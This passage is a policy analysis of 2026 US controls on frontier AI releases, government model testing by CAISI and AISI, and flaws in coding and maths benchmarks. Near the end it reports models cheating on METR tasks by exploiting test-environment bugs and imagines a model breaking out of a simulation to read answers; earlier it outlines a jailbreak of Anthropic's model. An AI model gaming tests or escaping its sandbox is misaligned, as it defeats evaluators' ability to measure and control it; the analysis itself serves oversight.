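Accounts of 12 June conflict on whether Anthropic had a choice. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said that the administration neither begged nor asked, but gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

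On the calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and less dangerous than a universal one. He asked for more time and information, according to Politico's sources. Anthropic then made the argument publicly. It doubted that any developer could make a model that resists every jailbreak, and warned that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone.

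This was mostly a dispute about the threshold. Both sides accepted that Amazon's technique had worked, but they disagreed about how serious a jailbreak must be before the government removes a model. There was no agreed standard for that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
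- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. It might score high on the last, since Anthropic says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic wants to use the scores to decide how fast it must respond. A government could also use the scores, but it would still have to choose the score at which it acts.

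Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). It's hard to see what Anthropic failed to honour, because the framework was voluntary and unfinished. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

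Amazon's report may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before the launch. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, though a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly ended the company's access when asked. Anthropic was also suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. These facts don't prove that the security concern was a pretext, but a published test result would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

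### A negotiated end

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials could control who used it.

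Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity.

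CAISI tested the safeguards during this period, so the outcome did not depend on bargaining alone. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, their judgement is hard to reconcile with the decision to impose controls. CAISI's own report might show whether they did, but the public has only Anthropic's summary.

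The restriction still ended by negotiation, not through a formal licence application or a ruling by a court or appeal body. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had had to do to satisfy officials. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

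### GPT-5.6 and the vetted partners

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick let partners use Mythos 5 again. Sol is the most capable of the three models in the series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

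Officials probably did more than read a list of names sent by OpenAI, though that wording could mean only that. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was approving each customer, which Sam Altman had reportedly told his staff. TechCentral quotes Altman as writing publicly that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The Stack, also citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20.

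OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending networks. It called the limited release a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. It said it would meanwhile help the administration develop the framework and a "repeatable process" for later models.

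Neither OpenAI nor the government publicly cited a government test result as the reason for the request. OpenAI's own tests put Sol below the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

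Sol also roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability, while producing about a third as much text. An official could have asked for a delay because of that result alone if they thought any model at Mythos level should go through the administration. This is only a guess at the government's reasoning, but it shows how a model that passes its developer's threshold can still fail someone else's.

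The administration approved a broad release, and OpenAI began offering Sol to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. Quartz (2026) reports that federal agencies had been evaluating the model in the meantime. Outsiders could read the test results OpenAI published, and METR had tested the model under its non-disclosure agreement, but outsiders could not examine the agencies' evaluation. The public record doesn't show what the agencies tested or whether the approval depended on the result, though the review may have been thorough and found nothing alarming. OpenAI had no published procedure to follow and, as far as is known, no formal decision it could have appealed.

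### Is the scheme voluntary in practice?

Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ..." if they don't follow the order's pathway. He said this on the record and runs the office that issues the licences, so his statement is better evidence of pressure than any anonymous quotation about a "de-facto licensing regime".

Both accounts of 12 June suggest that Anthropic had little real choice. According to Sacks, it refused a request and lost both models within hours, while the person close to Anthropic says there was no real request to refuse. Two weeks later, OpenAI did as officials asked. It may have agreed for the reason it gave, but it had also just seen what happened to its main rival.

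However, officials imposed the controls on Anthropic even though it had worked with the government on testing before the launch. A developer might conclude that taking part brings no protection, which would weaken the incentive to volunteer. In its brief on the order, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance.

Critics have arguably made too much of both episodes. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 13, both less than the 30 days of early access in the order, and both ended in a full public release. Officials let organisations that defend important systems use Mythos 5 before they allowed Fable 5 back, which is roughly in line with the order's aim. Sacks denied that the administration was trying to control the industry more broadly. And if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as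 officials believed, 18 days without a new chatbot would have been a small sacrifice to prevent attacks on banks or hospitals.

But when Lutnick imposed the controls on 12 June "until further notice", nobody knew they would last 18 days. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and he lifted them only after the company had changed its product and made promises about future models. Some of the improvisation is excusable because the government was acting in an emergency, before its own framework was ready. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the country lacks both a trusted process for evaluating these risks and proportionate remedies for them. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block the technique within a week while Fable 5 stayed online.

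The threat also depends on the legal theory that remote use of a model is an export, which a court might reject. If it did, BIS would have much less power over models that stay on their developers' servers, and refusing would be a more realistic choice. Short restrictions make it less likely that a court will decide the question. Legion sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A developer that expects to resume sales within weeks has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, even if it thinks it would win.

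## Government testers that publish their results

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of the findings. CAISI has published detailed reports on other models, including their hacking ability, while keeping some of its test tasks private. The UK's AISI has done the same.

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

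The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards institute NIST. Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Its tasks were to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press.

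OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with CAISI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and said it had renegotiated the older two. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the department's website (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The administration has not disclosed the agreements' terms, so outsiders don't know whether a developer can stop CAISI from publishing a result.

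By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder. NIST's list of CAISI news up to June 2026 includes only a few of them. Some of the rest may have been small or repeated tests that didn't merit a report. But the reports CAISI published in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about Chinese open models, which it could download without needing permission. They include American models mainly for comparison.

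### A published test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. It used nine benchmarks across five fields and kept the tasks in two benchmarks private. These were PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and a set of abstract ARC Prize puzzles that a few outside companies may have seen. The table gives some of the scores.

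| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

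CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ, like a student's, and each task a difficulty δ, like an exam question's. It assumes that the odds of success depend only on θ − δ, and finds the values that best fit all the scores. On the resulting scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

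CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own tests had put it level with models only two months old. DeepSeek might reply that CAISI configured the model badly or picked tests on which it does poorly. CAISI anticipated both objections by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond and by committing to a set of benchmarks before it saw any results.

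CAISI also disclosed weaknesses in its evaluation. It ran only part of the hacking test on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and computing budget. DeepSeek could rerun the public tests with other settings and publish the difference.

It could not do that with PortBench, and the two private tests account for much of the gap. DeepSeek's model came within a point of Opus 4.6 on the science questions but was at least 16 points behind on each private test. Either contamination or a flaw in PortBench that happened to hurt DeepSeek would explain this pattern. DeepSeek's model was also 14 points behind on the hacking puzzles, whose tasks are public, so CAISI's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on tasks that nobody else can check.

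In July CAISI published a longer report on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes the developer's claim that the model's coding ability lies between those of two recent versions of Claude Opus, and explains next to it why CAISI disagrees. CAISI also found that using a prompt recommended by Z.ai changed the mathematics scores by 5–10%, so a tester that ignored the recommendation would have underrated the model.

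The GLM-5.2 report also includes hacking scores for American models, which CAISI tested with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% against 65.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. Only Mythos Preview would meet a 50% threshold on ExploitBench, and only GPT-5.5 would meet a 68% threshold on the puzzles. Readers of these figures can ask which test an official had in mind when he told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

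A month after Trump ordered a classified test of hacking ability, another part of the government was publishing hacking scores for some of the same companies' models.

### How publication stopped

CAISI published that report after officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal first reported the order on 9 June, in a story that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to people familiar with the matter, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI was to continue testing internally. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement.

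No official has confirmed this on the record. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but in the remarks Ramkumar quoted, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Ramkumar's sources saw a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials resented Cairncross' growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

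Some reports still came out during the halt. CAISI (2026) finished its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. On 23 July it published a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, since these reports tend to make American models look good, but nobody has publicly explained why they were released.

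Members of both parties objected. Budd, the Republican senator, wrote on 26 June that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to provide the "specific justifications" for blocking the reports by 1 September. Khanna (2026) was mainly concerned that the latest reports did not cover censorship. In 2025 the administration had told CAISI to test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI reported on censorship in its first study of DeepSeek, in September 2025 (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

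CAISI was losing directors at the same time. The White House forced one out in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish CAISI in law, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026)).

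In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The June instruction was supposed to last while the agencies implemented the order, but they had finished the framework by 3 August, so implementation no longer seems to explain the silence. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so officials could probably release much of what it has withheld.

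### AISI's simulated network attack

AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. In the main test, the model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database by finding weak machines, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that AISI divides the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and gives the model a standard harness and a widely used set of hacking tools.

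AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives average progress as well as the number of successes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI also reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles but failed to complete a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site.

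AISI acknowledged that the test network had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI's report does not list the flaws planted in the network, and it does not include the instructions given to the model or the transcripts of the ten attempts. AISI refers readers to a separate paper for a fuller description of the network. AISI also doesn't say in the report whether Mythos Preview's safeguards were on, though it disclosed this in the later report on Kimi K3.

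### Objections that don't require the tasks

A reader with no access to the network can still make several serious criticisms.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times out of ten, but this is weak evidence of progress, because two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction nearly one time in five. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* recounts stronger evidence of improvement: the later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

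Critics can also dispute the token budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so the result probably understates what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. Others could argue that the result overstates the danger because the test had no defenders. AISI has said it is building harder tests with active defences.

If three attempts reached step 32 and all ten averaged 22 steps, the seven failures must have averaged about 18. The model typically got a little over halfway, which raises the question of what stopped it.

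A critic would need the tasks or the transcripts to answer that. An unreliable machine might have ended some attempts early. The model completed all 32 steps three times, so none of them is impossible, but a shortcut might make one much easier than AISI intended. The planted flaws might resemble published examples that the model had seen in training. Someone who doubted AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours would have to let some experts try.

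Publishing several reports also lets outsiders compare them and ask about differences they couldn't see if the results were secret. In July, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the same model 24%. The joint report doesn't explain the difference, which is small and may come from a change in the set-up.

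Published results also help people judge whether a test is still useful. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, although it was far weaker than the best American models on ExploitBench. Four closed models had already completed The Last Ones, two of them in most of their attempts. If a government set its threshold at one success on this network, it would now treat Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview alike.

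### Results that bind nobody

Neither CAISI nor AISI can stop a release, because CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and AISI is not a regulator. AISI's report on Mythos Preview ends with advice to organisations that run networks, such as installing security updates and keeping proper logs, and places no requirements on Anthropic. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the date by which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights, which gave defenders a little warning.

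Other officials can still use the results in binding decisions. Kessler of BIS, for instance, pointed to CAISI when a House committee questioned the export controls on Anthropic. A developer in that position has good reason to care whether CAISI got its facts right, even though CAISI didn't make the decision.

It would therefore help to know whether developers see these reports in draft and what they can change. AISI doesn't say in its report whether Anthropic reviewed it. CAISI quotes DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published claims but doesn't mention asking either company for comment. The American developers' agreements may let them review drafts, but the terms are not public. METR was more open about OpenAI's power to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

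A developer that reviews a draft of the tester's report can catch mistakes, such as the use of wrong settings, but it can also tone down an embarrassing conclusion. Readers can't tell which happened unless the tester discloses the review and says what changed.

### Would publication deter developers?

Both bodies depend on developers to give them unreleased models and to switch off the safeguards. A developer that expects a damaging report might refuse, and the government would then know less about the most dangerous models than if it had kept its results secret. This is probably the best argument against publishing everything.

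CAISI's record doesn't settle whether companies will cooperate with a tester that publishes their results. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements while CAISI was still publishing, and the Commerce Department announced them four days after the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the companies could see that CAISI's critical reports were about Chinese models and that it had not published most of its evaluations, so they may have signed because they expected their own results to stay private. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI after the halt, but it might have done so because it preferred a civilian tester to the NSA.

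AISI is a better test of the argument, because it published detailed results on a leading American model and, about a month later, on a newer version. The first publication evidently did not deter Anthropic from sharing. However, a report that a model is a big step forward is good publicity as well as a warning. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence notes that sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, and AISI's results gave the company independent support. A report that a developer's safeguards were easy to break would be a harder test of the developer's willingness to share.

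A tester can reduce the risk of driving developers away by waiting until a model is on sale, leaving out details of its design and letting the developer publish a reply. It can do all of this and still publish the score and the method. If developers still refused to take part, the government would have to choose between keeping results secret and legally requiring developers to provide access. The argument that publishing a score would drive developers away is weaker for the classified scheme, because export controls and government contracts put pressure on them to take part.

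## What public and held-out benchmarks show about finding errors

CAISI, AISI and many testers outside government keep some of their tasks private. They have good reason to, because a model can do well on a published test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. But hidden tasks can be broken too, and fewer people can notice. Several audits in 2026 give some idea of how common broken tasks are and who finds them.

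### Why testers hide their tasks

Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, which may include a test's tasks or answers.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, is especially exposed to this. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. Software tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. But the projects are public, so the human programmers' fixes are on the internet too.

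OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns to get details of each task out of three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could recite the original fix or exact details of the instructions for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced. GPT-5 might have given answers away in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the most serious cases for leaks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed at tasks they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this adds to a score.

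A developer can also tune a model or its harness to a test without memorising any answers. ARC Prize reportedly tried this with its ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. With a harness built around particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, according to the technology site Noqta.

ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks and withholds two other sets. It tests leading models on a "semi-private" set, which requires sending the tasks to the developers' servers under agreements that the developers keep no data. It admits that these tasks may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It uses the other withheld set for a competition, and only a few trusted parties can see that set.

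ARC Prize can also look for signs that a model was tuned to the public tasks by comparing its scores on the public and hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official test, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder. The gap is too small to prove tuning.

When a high score leads to a restriction, a developer might train its model to fail the known tasks. Hiding the tasks also makes this harder.

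### Two public coding benchmarks

OpenAI also looked for broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in an audit published in February 2026. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws.

In 49 of these tasks, the tests are too strict. For example, one task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests fail any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mention. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things that aren't in the instructions. One of these tasks comes from a repair that fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three bugs, but the instructions describe only one.

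A model will usually fail if it has to guess the name of a function, but will pass if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a required setting. A high score on tasks like these may reflect memory more than programming ability.

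The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of all 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could explain most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. CAISI still used the benchmark in its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Readers of that report could look up OpenAI's audit of the benchmark and decide how much weight to give the scores, which they could not have done for a secret test.

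OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, so it was looking for tests that reject good answers and would have missed most tests that accept bad ones. This was a natural choice for a company that sells coding models and wants them to score well. A developer whose model is about to cross a release threshold would want a lower score. It would look for faults that had raised its score, and might not report tasks that were impossible to pass.

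OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited it too. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the code and investigated the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken.

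This time the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. Even with access to the tasks, tests and attempts, reviewers can disagree about which tasks are broken and why. A developer that challenges a task may therefore need someone to settle the disagreement as well as access to the evidence.

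Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for a different reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to their code. Even a perfectly written task can have this problem if the history is still in the model's working folder. The surest way to detect the copying is to read what the model did.

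Anyone could have done these audits, but they took a long time to appear. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove flawed tasks from an earlier benchmark. It had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI published the faults that the reviewers had missed.

### A mostly private mathematics benchmark

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and a computer program checks the answers. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public.

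*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark and reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, after human checks, was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the version released on 12 June, reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

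The two error rates are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark grew between reviews and the reviewers had much better tools in 2026. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, no model could solve more than 2% of it, so AI could hardly have helped to check the answers. Still, a tester that relied on the first review would have thought its test was about 95% sound.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the errors were "small but critical", and every model's score rose after the update while the ranking stayed much the same. That is reassuring for anyone who uses FrontierMath to compare models, but not for an official with a fixed threshold. Errors that take 15 points off every model's score could put all of the models below the threshold without changing their ranking.

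OpenAI was in a better position than its rivals to find these errors. It paid for the benchmark and owns the 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI can see all of them and all but 50 of the solutions, and that Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. If Anthropic's model failed a problem, Anthropic could not check whether the official answer was right, but OpenAI probably could. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, which Epoch AI had needed the company's permission to disclose.

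Outsiders can still question how Epoch AI runs the test, because it publishes the full prompt. Under that prompt, a model has 1,000,000 tokens per problem and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. The answer must run in under 30 seconds. A developer that thought these limits were too tight could say so without seeing the private problems.

### Did secrecy hide the errors?

The audits don't show that private tests contain more errors than public ones. FrontierMath had the highest error rate of the three benchmarks, but it also has the hardest problems, and its reviewers may have defined errors more strictly. OpenAI examined barely a quarter of SWE-bench Verified. The flaws in that public benchmark remained for 18 months, about as long as those in FrontierMath, which was private. Hard tasks with reliable answers are difficult to write, and finding the mistakes takes expert labour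 that nobody may be willing to pay for.

The owner of a private test can also find errors in it. Epoch AI found errors in its own, and METR removed faulty tasks from its suite before it reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The NSA could presumably do the same with its classified benchmark. OpenAI argues that AI models have made such checks cheaper, and an agency could use a model to check its test if it had a suitable one on secure computers.

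Secrecy has more effect on who can start an audit and who learns the result. OpenAI could examine the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro without anyone's permission, but most people had to wait for Epoch AI to decide that FrontierMath was worth reviewing. Epoch AI then announced the error rate and the number of problems it had changed, so readers knew not to rely on the old scores. An agency with a classified test could correct its tasks and tell nobody. A developer whose model had crossed the threshold on the old version would then have no reason to ask for a new score.

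### OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3

In July, OpenAI disputed its models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3 and blamed the official harness. It found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and the old messages summarised, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

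According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. A common set-up is the better way to compare models, but OpenAI's settings were closer to what its customers use. OpenAI's approach is probably more informative for measuring how much damage a model could do, because an attacker will use the best harness available.

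By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score, labeled, so GPT-6 Astra has one score of 62.7% and another of 99.9%. ARC Prize also lists the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With OpenAI's context-management features, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even "none". If an agency had set a threshold of 60%, Astra would have crossed it in the standard harness only at the highest level of effort, since it scored 59.3% at the next level down.

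Labels don't prevent every mistake. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW could correct the comparison because ARC Prize had disclosed which harness produced each score.

Publication also lets outsiders check whether ARC Prize follows its own rules and ask about apparent discrepancies. Its testing policy limits runs on the semi-private set to $10,000 each, yet the listed costs for Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791. This may have an innocent explanation, such as an exception for ARC-AGI-3 or an out-of-date policy.

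OpenAI could make its case without the semi-private games because the harness's code is open source and OpenAI could test it on 25 public games.

### When a model cheats

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It usually treats these attempts as failures, which gave the 11.3-hour estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

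Long tasks made the choice of rule especially important. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled human 16 hours or more, as The Decoder points out, so a few attempts at these can change the estimate a lot. When METR excluded attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

Each of the three rules has a drawback. If METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut first. If it counts the attempt as a success, it gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempt out avoids both problems but discards evidence.

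The choice is harder in a hacking test, because cheating can be a form of hacking. In the hypothetical Larkfield case, an attempt doesn't count if the model exploits a fault in the simulation. If the model broke out of the simulation and read the answers on the computer running the test, it would fail under the office's rule. But it would also have broken into a real machine, which ought to worry the office more than a success would. Larkfield might reply that the office had protected the machine badly or worded the instructions carelessly. METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so this would be reasonable to investigate.

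### How a few bad tasks can change the outcome

Suppose the office replaces its simulated network with 50 separate hacking tasks. A model that passes at least 30 of them (60%) becomes a covered model. The office tests two models and later finds that some of the tasks are faulty.

| | Reported score | Fault | Score without the faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 28 of 50 (56%), not covered | Ten tasks are impossible to pass | 28 of 40 (70%), covered |
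| Second model | 32 of 50 (64%), covered | Six of the passes came from faulty scorers | 26 of 44 (59%), not covered |

The first model's score was already uncertain. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of the hacking problems the office cares about, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 50), or 14 percentage points. The model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%, a range that includes the threshold.

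The ten impossible tasks are a separate problem, because they lower every model's score and cap it at 80%. A model had to pass 30 of the 40 working tasks to reach the threshold, so the office had in effect set it at 75% instead of the intended 60%. Removing the impossible tasks corrects this, but the new score of 70% is still uncertain, with a range of about 56% to 84% that includes the 60% threshold.

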